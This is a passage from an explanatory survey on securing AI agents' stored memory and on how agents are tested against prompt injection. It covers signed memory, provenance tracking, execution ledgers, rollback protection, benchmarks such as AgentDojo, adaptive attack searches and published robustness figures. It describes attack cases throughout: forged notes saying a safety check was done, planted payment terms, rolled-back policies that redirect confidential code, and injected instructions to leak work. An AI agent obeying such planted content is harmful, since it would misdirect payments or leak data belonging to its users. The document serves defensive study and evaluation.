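| Did the recorded event happen? | A log that only trusted code can write | A forged note that the finance team confirmed the bank details | A false delivery date |
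| Is this the latest version? | A record kept on other machines | May's memory file, restored after June's amendment | A false note that the assistant saved in the normal way |

### Who wrote it?

*SMSR*, a design for signed memory, sends every legitimate write through a trusted service that holds a secret key K. *SMSR* (2026) defines a tag that the service computes for each entry i:

tag_i = HMAC_K(content_i ‖ session_i ‖ time_i)

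HMAC is a standard way to compute a short code, called a tag, from a text and a secret key. When the agent searches its memory, the system drops every entry whose tag doesn't match. To forge an entry, an intruder without the key would have to guess a 256-bit tag. The key has to stay out of the memory store and the application's code, or the intruder could read it.

A tag of this kind shows that the service accepted the entry. If each writer has its own key, a signature also identifies the writer. *MutMem* (2026) signs changes to existing memories, including changes to how readily the system retrieves them, so that an auditor can distinguish an authorised change from an unsigned edit.

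A signature doesn't show that an entry is true. If an attacker takes over a plugin with write permission, the plugin's false entries get valid signatures. Rahman and Kim tested signing against this attacker, using reworded FARMA notes, which falsely record a safety check as complete. The attack succeeded in 99% of trials against GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and in 44% against Llama-3.1-8B, almost exactly as often as with no defence. Signing also doesn't help against false notes that the assistant saves after reading an email, because the assistant is an authorised writer.

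### What did it come from?

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, add a record of sources to each signed entry. When the agent writes a note, the system lists the entries that were in its context and gives each a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the note. It also gives every entry a risk level: 0 for trusted content, 1 for notes derived from trusted content, 2 for notes derived from untrusted content, and 3 for outside content such as web pages. A new note c takes the highest level among its significant sources:

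level(c) = max of level(p), over all sources p with w(p, c) > τ

Here w(p, c) is the weight of source p, and τ is a threshold that the developer sets. Suppose the assistant writes a note based on the contract, at level 0, and the supplier's email, at level 3. If their weights are 0.6 and 0.8 and the threshold is 0.3, both count, and the note gets level 3. A single untrusted source that counts is enough to raise the note's level, however many trusted sources support it.

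The assistant can still use this note to answer the manager's questions. But before a sensitive action, such as a payment or an outgoing message, the software checks which memory entries the action's details depend on. If any of them has an untrusted source, the software can refuse the action, ask the user, or replace the doubtful detail, for example by taking the account number from a trusted bill instead of an email.

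FIDES, Microsoft's information-flow system, also labels data by trust, but Ouyang and Hou point out that its labels last only for one run. MemLineage stores the label inside the signed entry, so the label survives into the next session and editing it breaks the signature. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) applies a similar inheritance rule, under which a note derived from an untrusted web page stays untrusted even after the agent paraphrases it.

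The evidence for MemLineage mostly demonstrates its logic. In a scripted test with no live model, signatures alone stopped one of three types of memory attack, and MemLineage stopped all three. Signatures failed, for instance, when the agent had summarised a malicious document into a note of its own. In a test with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. Zero in 20 trials doesn't rule out a true rate as high as 16% with MemLineage.

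Ouyang and Hou also tried six attacks on banking tasks, using an agent they had set up to trust instructions in tool results. All six succeeded without a defence, and none did with MemLineage. The agent completed two of the six tasks when MemLineage only refused suspicious payments, and four when it replaced the attacker's values with trusted ones. The trusted values came from the benchmark's own answers, so a company would need an equally reliable source, such as invoice records from its bank.

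The system's main weakness is how it estimates influence. The simplest method gives every entry in the context a weight of 1, which loses no recorded source but marks many harmless notes as untrusted. A second model can estimate the weights more finely, but its estimates may fall as the agent summarises its own summaries. If the weight starts at 0.9 and drops by 30% at each step, it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, at the fifth step. With a threshold of 0.3, the system then ignores the link to the malicious document.

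By default, MemLineage treats an entry with no significant source as trusted. An attack therefore also succeeds if the agent saves a note without recording where it came from. Ouyang and Hou confirmed both failures. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on entries without recorded sources, but it also blocks actions based on a reminder the user saved directly.

### Did the recorded event happen?

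Proof-of-Execution Memory, the defence that Rahman and Kim propose against forged records of completed checks, doesn't examine the agent's memory at all. It keeps a separate ledger of the safety steps that the agent has carried out. Only the trusted code that performs these steps can write to the ledger, and it adds an entry when a step runs. Each entry contains a code that depends on the previous entry:

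m_i = HMAC_k(a_i ‖ x_i ‖ s_i ‖ p_i), with p_i = m_(i−1)

- a_i is the action, such as confirming bank details.
- x_i is the subject of the action, such as a particular supplier.
- s_i is the number of the step in the agent's work.
- p_i is the code from the previous entry. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word GENESIS.
- m_i is the new entry's own code.
- k is a secret key that only the trusted software holds.

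Suppose the purchasing assistant has confirmed the bank details of two suppliers. The ledger might look like this, with invented codes cut to four characters:

| Entry | a_i | x_i | s_i | p_i | m_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirm bank details | Supplier A | 4 | GENESIS | 7c1f |
| 2 | Confirm bank details | Supplier B | 9 | 7c1f | e05a |

An attacker who wants the assistant to skip the check for Supplier C might change "Supplier A" to "Supplier C" in entry 1. The software then recomputes the code, gets something other than 7c1f and rejects the ledger. The attacker can't work out the right code without k. Deleting entry 1 fails too, because entry 2 still refers to 7c1f. Deleting entry 2 would leave a valid, shorter ledger, but the assistant would merely confirm Supplier B's details again.

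When the agent decides to skip a safety step, the software verifies the whole ledger and looks for an entry with the same action and subject. If it finds one, the agent may skip the step. Otherwise the software runs the step, whatever the agent's memory contains.

Reworded forgeries failed in all 300 trials with each of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. At 95% confidence, the true success rate for each model is at most 1.3%. These are old models, but the result should carry over to newer ones because the software makes the final decision. Unlike the SENTINEL filter, the defence never refused a skip that a real entry supported. Checking a ledger of 1,000 entries took about 1.5 milliseconds.

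Rahman and Kim also attacked the ledger directly. They added an entry without the key, relied on a genuine entry for a different subject, and planted a note describing the subject as exempt from the check. All three attempts failed. A simplified check that looked only for the action, ignoring the subject and the codes, did not stop the first two.

The protection covers only the decisions the developer has chosen to guard. If it guards payments but not outgoing email, a forged note can still lead the assistant to send a contract to the wrong person. Entries also never expire, so a check from January would let the assistant skip one in June, even if the supplier had changed banks in between. And an entry has no field for the outcome, so the developer would have to make sure the code records a confirmation only when the finance team has said yes, not whenever the assistant has asked.

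### Is it the latest version?

Jin and colleagues, who built ElephantAgent, tested a rollback on an organisation's project file. The old version approved an outside company's code-review service. The new version withdrew that approval for confidential work and named an internal service instead. The attacker stopped the agent, restored its earlier files and let it resume. When the user asked the agent to send confidential code to the currently authorised service, it sent the code to the outside company.

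The restored file was genuine, so checking its content or signature would not have detected the attack. A list of approved hashes on the same machine wouldn't help, because the attacker can restore the old list along with the old file. The reference that the file is checked against has to be stored where the attacker can't roll it back.

One simple reference is a counter that only goes up. *Opal* (2026), a private memory system for personal assistants, stores a counter value with the memory and rejects stored data that carries an old value. ElephantAgent keeps a full history instead, which it can also use for recovery. Its ledger runs as a service on several separate, hardware-protected copies. For each user request, the process works as follows:

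1. A trusted component called the Context Guard collects the agent's tool descriptors, instructions, transcript and notes, and computes a digest, which is a hash of them all.
2. It asks the ledger for the latest digest and includes a fresh random number in the question. The ledger service signs its answer together with that number, so an attacker can't reuse an old answer.
3. If the step number and digest match, the agent starts work. If they don't, the Context Guard stops the request before the model sees anything.
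4. After the agent has finished, the Context Guard sends the new digest to the ledger. It updates the agent's stored state only once the ledger has accepted the digest as the next step.

Suppose the old project file belongs to step 12 and the new one to step 13. After the rollback, the local files produce the digest for step 12, but the ledger returns step 13, so the agent doesn't start. Editing the project file by hand also changes the digest, so the user has to approve the exact change before the next request.

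Jin and colleagues compared ElephantAgent with five other defences, using the same model and ten trials each.

| Defence | What it checks or changes | Rollbacks that succeeded, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 10 |
| MemLineage | Signatures and sources of memory entries | 10 |
| A-MemGuard | Whether related memories agree | 7 |
| Tool pinning | Whether a tool descriptor has changed since approval | 10 |
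| ACE | Where a plan would send data | 10 |
| Tool Result Parsing | Removes everything but the needed data from tool results | 10 |
| ElephantAgent | Whether the whole state is the latest | 0 |

The other five defences weren't designed to stop a rollback, so the table is weak evidence of their quality. Tool pinning and ACE, for example, stopped every rug pull in the same study. Jin and colleagues also had to use a third party's version of MemLineage. In the three trials where A-MemGuard prevented the leak, its model happened to classify the old policy as unsafe for the task.

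Ten trials alone are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%. The stronger evidence is that comparing digests doesn't depend on a model's judgement, and Jin and colleagues prove that it works under their assumptions. They also attacked the mechanism itself 140 times, for instance with a fake ledger service or a crash during an update, and every attack failed.

On five coding tasks, the protected agent took 2% to 7% longer than the original, or 0.6 to 1.0 extra seconds per trial, after the researchers removed random variation in the model's speed. Both versions completed every task.

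### What the ledger check depends on

The proof assumes that the protected hardware works and that the software inside it is sound. That software includes the program that runs the agent, so a flaw there could let an attacker bypass the check. The proof also assumes that the model provider, the connection to it, and the user who approves the starting state and any later edits are trustworthy, and that the attacker can't forge signatures or find two states with the same digest.

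ElephantAgent stops the agent whenever it can't complete the check. An attacker can therefore stop the agent by deleting the stored files or blocking access to the ledger, but can't make it use old state. Jin and colleagues recommend the system for high-risk work such as financial transactions, where stopping is usually better than acting on the wrong instructions.

The check doesn't stop false content that arrives through normal inputs. When the assistant reads the supplier's email and saves the thirty-day limit, the Context Guard computes a new digest that covers the false note and sends it to the ledger. The false note is now part of the latest authorised state, and every later check passes. The digest also leaves out working files, such as logs, until the agent opens them. When Jin and colleagues changed one of these files between two requests, the check passed in all ten trials and the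 planted text reached the agent.

### Old entries in an up-to-date store

The latest version of a memory store may still contain entries that no longer apply. Many memory systems keep a replaced fact for their records and mark it as invalid. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether these systems withhold the old fact from the agent. In a test with no attacker, they gave five systems an old policy and its replacement, and asked nine models to choose between a safe and an unsafe action.

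Two systems returned the old policy along with the new one, one of them only after the researchers changed a default setting. Both ranked the old policy first in every scenario, perhaps because its wording was usually more absolute. The models took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1%. Telling them to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, since nothing in the text showed which policy was outdated. When the software removed entries marked as invalid before passing the rest to the model, the models never took the unsafe action.

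A filter like this works only if the system has marked the right entries. When the researchers supplied the change of policy as ordinary text, three of the five systems never marked the old policy as invalid. The other two marked it in four and six of nine scenarios. One of those two did not expose the mark to applications, so a developer could not have filtered on it.

An attacker might also replay an out-of-date tool result, such as a genuine "payment approved" message from an earlier task, much as someone could once move an encrypted reasoning block into another conversation. *TRAP* (2026) tested three remedies, and each prevented every error that the replayed results had caused. The software can tie each result to the call that produced it, so that an old result never reaches the agent. It can give each result a ticket that permits only one action. Or it can attach a version number to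 the relevant record and refuse an action if the record has changed since. Tying the result only to an object, such as an invoice, wasn't enough, because an attacker could replay an old result about the same invoice.

### Returning to an earlier clean state

If false content has already entered the state, the user can go back to a version from before it arrived. ElephantAgent keeps encrypted copies of earlier states to make this possible. In ten trials, an agent read a release notice to which an attacker had added an instruction to reveal the agent's current work. GPT-6 Astra then examined the recorded history and correctly identified the step where the instruction entered in every trial. It raised no alarms in ten clean sessions. Each time, ElephantAgent restored the state from the step before the attack in about 1.8 seconds and closed the old ledger so that nobody could bring back the contaminated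 state.

The planted text in this test was an instruction, which is easier to recognise than a false fact. An auditor who read a false statement that penalties start after thirty days would need the contract to detect the error. If nobody notices the error for months, recovery also discards months of legitimate changes, which the user has to make again.

Recovery can cause new errors because it rarely restores everything at once. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that removes malware from a program, scans it and records that it is clean. If someone restores the program from before the clean-up but keeps the scan record, the agent may release the malware as safe. The researchers ran 347 tasks on each of five agent systems and then restored a random checkpoint. In 67.2% of the 1,735 runs, part of the agent's state that the checkpoint didn't cover came back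 in a different version. This never happened with the one system that saved the files and memory of the whole working environment.

Even restoring a complete copy of the machine doesn't undo what the agent has done elsewhere. If the purchasing assistant pays an invoice and then returns to an earlier state, its records show the invoice as unpaid, and it may pay again. Only 2.3% of the runs had lost the record of an outside action, but few of the tasks involved outside actions. The researchers therefore built 96 workflows with payments, messages and similar actions, and caused a failure between the action and its recording. When the agent acted first and recorded afterwards, recovery went wrong in 90 workflows, mostly because the agent repeated the action. Recording first was no better, with 93 failures, because the agent then skipped actions it had never taken.

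Few developers seem to have dealt with this problem. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 of 435 works on long-running agents provide any way to roll back, and a careless recovery can restore a revoked permission. ElephantAgent doesn't prevent duplicate payments either. The usual solution is to give each payment a unique identifier, so that the payment service ignores a repeated request. But an agent tends to word its requests slightly differently after a restart, so the software should derive the identifier from the invoice rather than let the model generate it.

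## How is an agent tested against manipulation in the middle of a task?

An agent's measured attack success rate depends on where the tester lets the attack enter, how many tries the attacker gets and what counts as success. Any of these choices can change the rate for the same agent by tens of percentage points.

### The parts of a sound test

Suppose a company wants to know whether a supplier's email could make its purchasing assistant reveal a competitor's prices. Testing this on the real mailbox would be dangerous, because a successful attack would send real prices to an outsider. The company therefore builds a sandbox, an isolated copy of the assistant's working environment filled with invented suppliers, contracts and messages. The assistant has its usual tools, but they act only on the invented data.

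The tester runs the task once with an ordinary email and again with the attacker's paragraph added, leaving everything else the same.

| Part of the test | In the supplier task | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with synthetic data | Invented contracts and a simulated mail server | The test itself leaks data or sends money |
| Clean run | The assistant answers an honest email | The tester blames the attack for a mistake the assistant makes anyway |
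| Stated point and kind of access | The attacker writes one email and sees nothing else | Readers can't tell who could carry out the attack |
| Goal checked in the final state | A program searches the sent mail for a competitor's prices | The tester counts an agent that claimed to send the prices but didn't |
| Check on the user's task | The reply gives the correct ten-day period | An assistant that refuses to read email gets a perfect score |

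### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined these parts in a benchmark that many later studies reuse. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, and the agent has 74 tools for reading and changing their data. The researchers wrote some of the data by hand, generated the rest with language models, and inspected everything the models produced.

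Each environment has a set of user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a set of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives its 629 attack cases:

(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629

For each user task, the researchers also recorded a sequence of tool calls that solves it. They therefore know which emails, files or web pages the agent will have to read, and can place the attacker's text where the agent will find it and where an outsider could plausibly have written it.

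After each run, one short program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was met, mainly from changes in the environment. The researchers chose not to have a language model judge the results, because an injection that misleads the agent might mislead the judge too. They report three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack.
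- Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

All three are necessary because an agent can resist an attack simply by being unable to carry it out. In the original tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often tried to follow the injected instructions but failed. AgentDojo therefore also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't complete that request, its failure to do so under attack is little evidence that it is secure.

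A final-state check detects only the harms that the tester defined in advance. If it checks for a bank transfer, it will miss that the agent also revealed the user's address in a search query. It would also miss the leaks through ordinary choices that Shahriar and colleagues found, such as registering for an event through a trade union, unless the tester treated the website's access log as part of the environment.

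### Attacks that return, wait or change stored state

In AgentDojo's standard cases, the attacker's text is already in place when the task begins, and the test ends with the task. *AgentDyn*, a later benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) describes, has longer workflows in which the agent has to change its plan as it goes. Some of its outside text contains instructions that the agent should follow, so a defence that ignores every instruction in a tool result would make the agent fail ordinary tasks.

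Other tests let the attacker intervene more than once. Yan and colleagues, for example, limited how many tool results the attacker could alter and measured the damage at several limits, which is more informative than measuring it at only one.

Delayed attacks need a test that continues after the first task has ended, as in the Sleeper Attack benchmark. Torres and colleagues restored a clean memory before each scenario, which keeps one attack from contaminating the next. The tester should also vary the order of any harmless sessions in the test, because order strongly affected Piet and colleagues' results. It also helps to record separately whether the agent saved the planted text, retrieved it and acted on it. Otherwise, an attack success rate of zero could mean either that the agent resisted the text or that it never saw it again.

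To simulate an out-of-band attack, the tester must change the stored files directly, as Jin and colleagues did in their rollback test. A fair comparison also needs a run in which the tester stops and restarts the agent without changing anything, because a restart alone may cause errors.

### Changing the architecture but not the model

Two agent products usually differ in both the model and the software around it. In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) held the model fixed by running eight agent designs, including AutoGPT and LangGraph, on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They gave the designs the same prompts, tools, search system and budgets wherever possible. The remaining differences were in how each design planned and retried, what it wrote to memory, how it controlled tool calls and how it delegated work.

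The tasks came from 91 questions in HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from more than one document. Each question became a conversation in which the agent planned its research, answered, cited its evidence and responded to follow-up questions. The researchers introduced the attacks gradually over several turns without resetting the agent in between. The 14 classes of attack targeted points such as memory, planning, search results and messages between agents.

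Puppala and colleagues counted a run as a security break if the record showed any of five things: a forbidden tool call, a forbidden argument, an action on behalf of the wrong party, an unauthorised change to the agent's goal or stored state, or a wrong answer caused by the attack. They attributed a wrong answer to the attack only if the record showed the attacker's content entering the agent's memory, plan or decisions, and otherwise treated it as an ordinary mistake. Two people labelled the ambiguous cases independently, and their agreement on a sample was substantial.

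The average break rate ranged from 29% for LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT. To find out why, the researchers switched off individual features in two of the agents. Without persistent memory, breaks from poisoned search results and manipulated plans fell by up to 35%. Without retries, the agents were much less vulnerable to attacks that run up the user's bill.

This is good evidence that architecture matters, but the exact rates are less reliable. For attacks that confuse an agent about who has authority, the paper labels only one of the eight designs as having a break rate of 30% or more in the standard set-up. The average could then be at most about 39%, but the paper reports 54%, so its average may leave some designs out. The ranking could also change with a newer model or with tasks that involve more than answering questions. The rates aren't comparable with AgentDojo's, because the paper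 counts an agent as broken if it adopts the attacker's goal, even if it never achieves that goal.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A fixed set of attacks measures only whether an agent resists those particular texts. A developer can train a model or a filter to recognise them without removing the underlying weakness. The SENTINEL filter's protection, for example, disappeared after someone reworded the forged notes. Debenedetti and colleagues warned about this in 2024 and designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which means those tests could no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

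An adaptive attacker knows about the defence or observes how the agent responds, and revises the attack until it works or the budget runs out. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked in 21.7% of cases on average, and the most successful adaptive attack in 41.8%.

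That gap probably overstates the effect of adapting. The researchers used 420 cases for the fixed attacks but only 40 for the adaptive ones, because each adaptive attack takes many runs, and they chose those 40 for being vulnerable. Still, other work also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a study of twelve defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Most of the twelve failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted.

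Adaptive tests tend to give the attacker generous conditions. In *AutoPI*, the attacking program receives the user's task, the agent's tool calls and replies, and a report of whether each attempt succeeded. An attacker who emails a company's assistant usually has none of this information, and each failed attempt might alert the company. Damianakis and Psounis therefore don't present their figures as estimates of real-world risk. Such tests are designed to find out whether a weakness exists and are less useful for predicting how often criminals will exploit it.

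A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove that no better one exists. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence, calls its own method "just one point in a much larger space". Combining methods partly addresses this problem. *Render Before Reading* (2026) pooled the attacks found by three methods, including human testing, and replayed them all against six models. It counted a case as broken if any attack in the pool worked, because different attackers may break different cases. The human testing involved seven experts, took 144 hours and cost about $20,000. Of the 2,894 strategies the experts submitted, 386 succeeded against at least one model.

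### Automated search on AgentDojo

Programs can search for attacks with less human effort than manual testing takes. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapts two search methods that others developed for jailbreaking (getting a model to produce forbidden content). GCG uses the model's internal calculations, so it requires a model the tester can download. TAP has a second language model propose and revise attacks, and needs only the target's responses.

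The researchers selected five user tasks and four attacker goals from each of AgentDojo's environments, making 80 pairs in total. They ran every search four times with different random seeds and tried each resulting attack six times. The table gives the average success rates for attacks tailored to one pair and for single texts meant to work across many pairs.

| Search method and target | Tailored to one pair | One text for many pairs |
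|---|---|---|
| GCG against Qwen3-4B | 23.0% | 24.1% |
| TAP against Qwen3-4B | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| TAP against GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.7% |

The two averages for GPT-5 are almost the same, but the tailored attacks broke about 14% of the pairs at least once, and the general ones broke 30%. The averages alone don't show that the tailored attacks worked fairly reliably on a few pairs, while the general ones worked occasionally on many.

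Attacks found on one model mostly failed on models from other companies. Hofer and colleagues took GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. The attacks succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the general attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time. The researchers didn't run this test for TAP, whose attacks are in ordinary language and might transfer better.

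Attacks also seem to transfer better from robust models to weaker ones than the other way around. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. A company that tests its agent with attacks collected from a weaker model may therefore see few of them succeed, which is only weak evidence that the agent is secure.

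The attacking model also affects the result. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as the attacker, the success rate of the general attacks fell from 45.2% to 10.7% against Qwen3-4B and from 4.7% to 0.4% against GPT-5. Some of the weaker attacker's outputs were refusals to write an attack, and a few warned the target that the text was malicious, so a target can look secure because the attacking model refuses to write attacks.

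The results also support checking outcomes with a program, as AgentDojo does. During the search, GPT-5-mini judged how well each attack was working. The final-state check confirmed only 29.4% of the attacks on GPT-5 that GPT-5-mini judged successful.

A single search can give misleading results by chance. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, ran 28 automated test campaigns against GPT-4o-mini and found an eightfold difference in outcomes between random seeds, which was larger than the effect of the settings they were comparing.

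### When thousands of attacks are the same attack

Developers retrain agents on the attacks that a search finds, but retraining on more attacks can produce a weaker agent than retraining on fewer. Zorz (2026) describes an experiment with this result in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*. Researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained one copy of the model on each program's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

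| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining, in the worst case | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

A difference of eight tasks could be partly due to chance, and the researchers chose the 40 test tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried.

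They say this happens because a search rewarded for success finds one trick that works and repeats it in different words. Both programs include a check meant to encourage variety, but it measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it satisfied the check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such copies learns to resist a few tricks and may remain vulnerable to the rest.

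The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, groups successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After about 250 tries per task, adaptive attackers hijacked at most 10% of the same 40 tasks on the three models tested this way. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%, so it hadn't become safer by refusing to work. Because PIPETTE changes both the attacks and how the agent learns from them, this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the variety of attacks.

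Damianakis and Psounis suggest reporting coverage next to the success rate. They use a published list that sorts injections into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 more specific forms, and they count how many of these produced at least one success. To see why this matters, let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the agent withstands an attacker who uses only class c. If a test covers the classes in S, and C contains all classes, then:

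min R_c over S ≥ min R_c over C

Leaving out a class of attack can only make the agent's worst result look better. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one technique. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently didn't explore it fully.

Success rate and coverage can rank two attackers differently. In another test they cite, an attacker that kept refining what worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct weaknesses, while one that kept trying new approaches succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81. Coverage is also limited, because it counts only the techniques on the list.

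### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can send one email can usually send another. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, gives results for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. Anthropic reported a figure of 78.6% after 200 attempts, whereas the formula, with p = 0.178 and k = 200, gives almost exactly 100%. The formula gives about 79% after only eight attempts.

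The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. The 17.8% is an average over scenarios, and the formula wrongly treats it as the chance in each one. If scenario i has its own chance p_i and there are n scenarios, the expected share broken after k attempts is:

S(k) = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

For any k above 1, S(k) is lower when the chances vary across scenarios than when they are all equal with the same average. This is because further attempts add nothing once an easy scenario has broken, which happens early, and the hard scenarios may never break.

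Both published figures would result if, for example, three of 14 scenarios couldn't be broken and the other 11 each broke 22.7% of the time.

| Attempts per scenario | Broken if all 14 have a 17.8% chance | Broken if 11 have a 22.7% chance and three have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 72.6% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The real chances surely vary more than this. Attempts may also depend on each other, because an adaptive attacker can learn from a failure or get stuck repeating an idea that doesn't work.

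There may have been about 14 scenarios, since 78.6% is 11 out of 14, and the 57.1% that Anthropic reported with safeguards is 8 out of 14. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of scenarios runs from about 49% to 95%, and making 200 attempts on each scenario doesn't make up for having so few scenarios.

The single-attempt rate is more relevant to a company that would notice and block a suspicious sender, and the 200-attempt rate to one whose agent reads public web pages all day. The setting matters just as much, since the same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards.

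### What zero successes can prove

When no attack succeeds, the true rate may still be above zero. Rahman and Kim's forged notes, for example, failed in all 300 trials against an agent that checked a ledger. With zero successes in n trials, a standard method called the Wilson interval gives this upper limit at 95% confidence:

upper limit = z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For 300 trials, this is 3.84 / 303.84, or about 1.3%. Another common method finds the rate at which 300 failures in a row would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives about 1.0%. The figures differ because the first comes from a two-sided interval and the second sets only an upper limit, so a report should state which method it used.

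| Trials with no success | Upper limit (Wilson, 95%) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16.1% |
| 129 | 2.9% |
| 300 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

The row for 129 matches a real result. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Zero successes in 300 trials can't rule out a serious weakness to an attacker who can keep trying. If the true success rate were at the limit of 1.3% per attempt, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a more than 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

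The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks the agent will face. Running one scenario 300 times gives a limit for that scenario only, and 300 rewordings of one trick may count as only a few independent trials. Testing with fixed attacks can't give a limit for an attacker who adapts, no matter how many of those attacks fail.

### A checklist for reporting results

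- **System:** Name the model version, the software around it, its tools and permissions, and any memory it keeps between tasks.
- **Access:** State what the attacker can read and write, when the attack enters, and whether the attacker knows the defence or sees the agent's responses.
- **Effort:** Give the number of attempts per scenario, the attacking model or the hours people spent, and the cost.
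- **Scenarios:** Say how many there were and how they were chosen, especially if earlier attacks had already broken them.
- **Success:** Define the attacker's goal, say what program or person checked it, and state whether the rate is a share of attempts or of scenarios.
- **Usefulness:** Report how many user tasks the agent completed in clean runs and how many under attack.
- **Repeated attempts:** Show the share of scenarios broken after one attempt, ten attempts and the full budget.
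- **Delayed attacks:** Separate the rates for saving, retrieving and acting on planted content, and give the number and order of the sessions in between.
- **Variety:** Group successful attacks by technique and list the techniques that the test left out.
- **Uncertainty:** Repeat searches with several random seeds and give confidence intervals, including for results of zero.

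## How well do current agents withstand manipulation?

The strongest agents now rarely follow a planted instruction on an attacker's first attempt, but an attacker who can keep trying still succeeds in some scenarios. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. Their tests mainly measure how often an agent obeys instructions hidden in outside content, such as a web page or an email.

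The figures below describe models released before November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and GPT-6.2 (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026) came out that month. Anthropic tested Fable 5.2 for prompt injection too, and Mowshowitz (2026) covers that part of the model's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The older figures may not hold for these new models, since a new version can be more robust on one kind of task and less robust on another.

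### Gray Swan's benchmark

The security company Gray Swan runs competitions to attack AI agents, called arenas, and builds a benchmark for indirect prompt injection from selected attacks. Both Anthropic and OpenAI report results on it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the benchmark covers coding, connected tools and computer use, in which the agent operates a computer through its screen. The attacker tries to steal or destroy data, take over a system or make an unauthorised payment. The attacks are a fixed set, so they don't adapt to the model under test.

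The score is an estimate of the chance that at least one attack works within a given number of attempts, averaged over the attacker's goals. A score of 2.0% after 15 attempts therefore means that an attacker with 15 tries would reach an average goal about once in 50 cases. The Decoder gives these figures from Anthropic's tests:

| Model | Chance of at least one success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
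| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and their scores differ by 0.2 points. This gives a rough idea of how much a score can move without a change to the underlying model. Opus 5's 0.6-point lead over Mythos 5 is not much larger, but its 3.5-point improvement over Opus 4.8 is more convincing.

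In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5's result as the best yet on this benchmark, and Opus 5 beat it the following month. But on each of Anthropic's own coding and computer-use tests, Mythos 5 scored between two older models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

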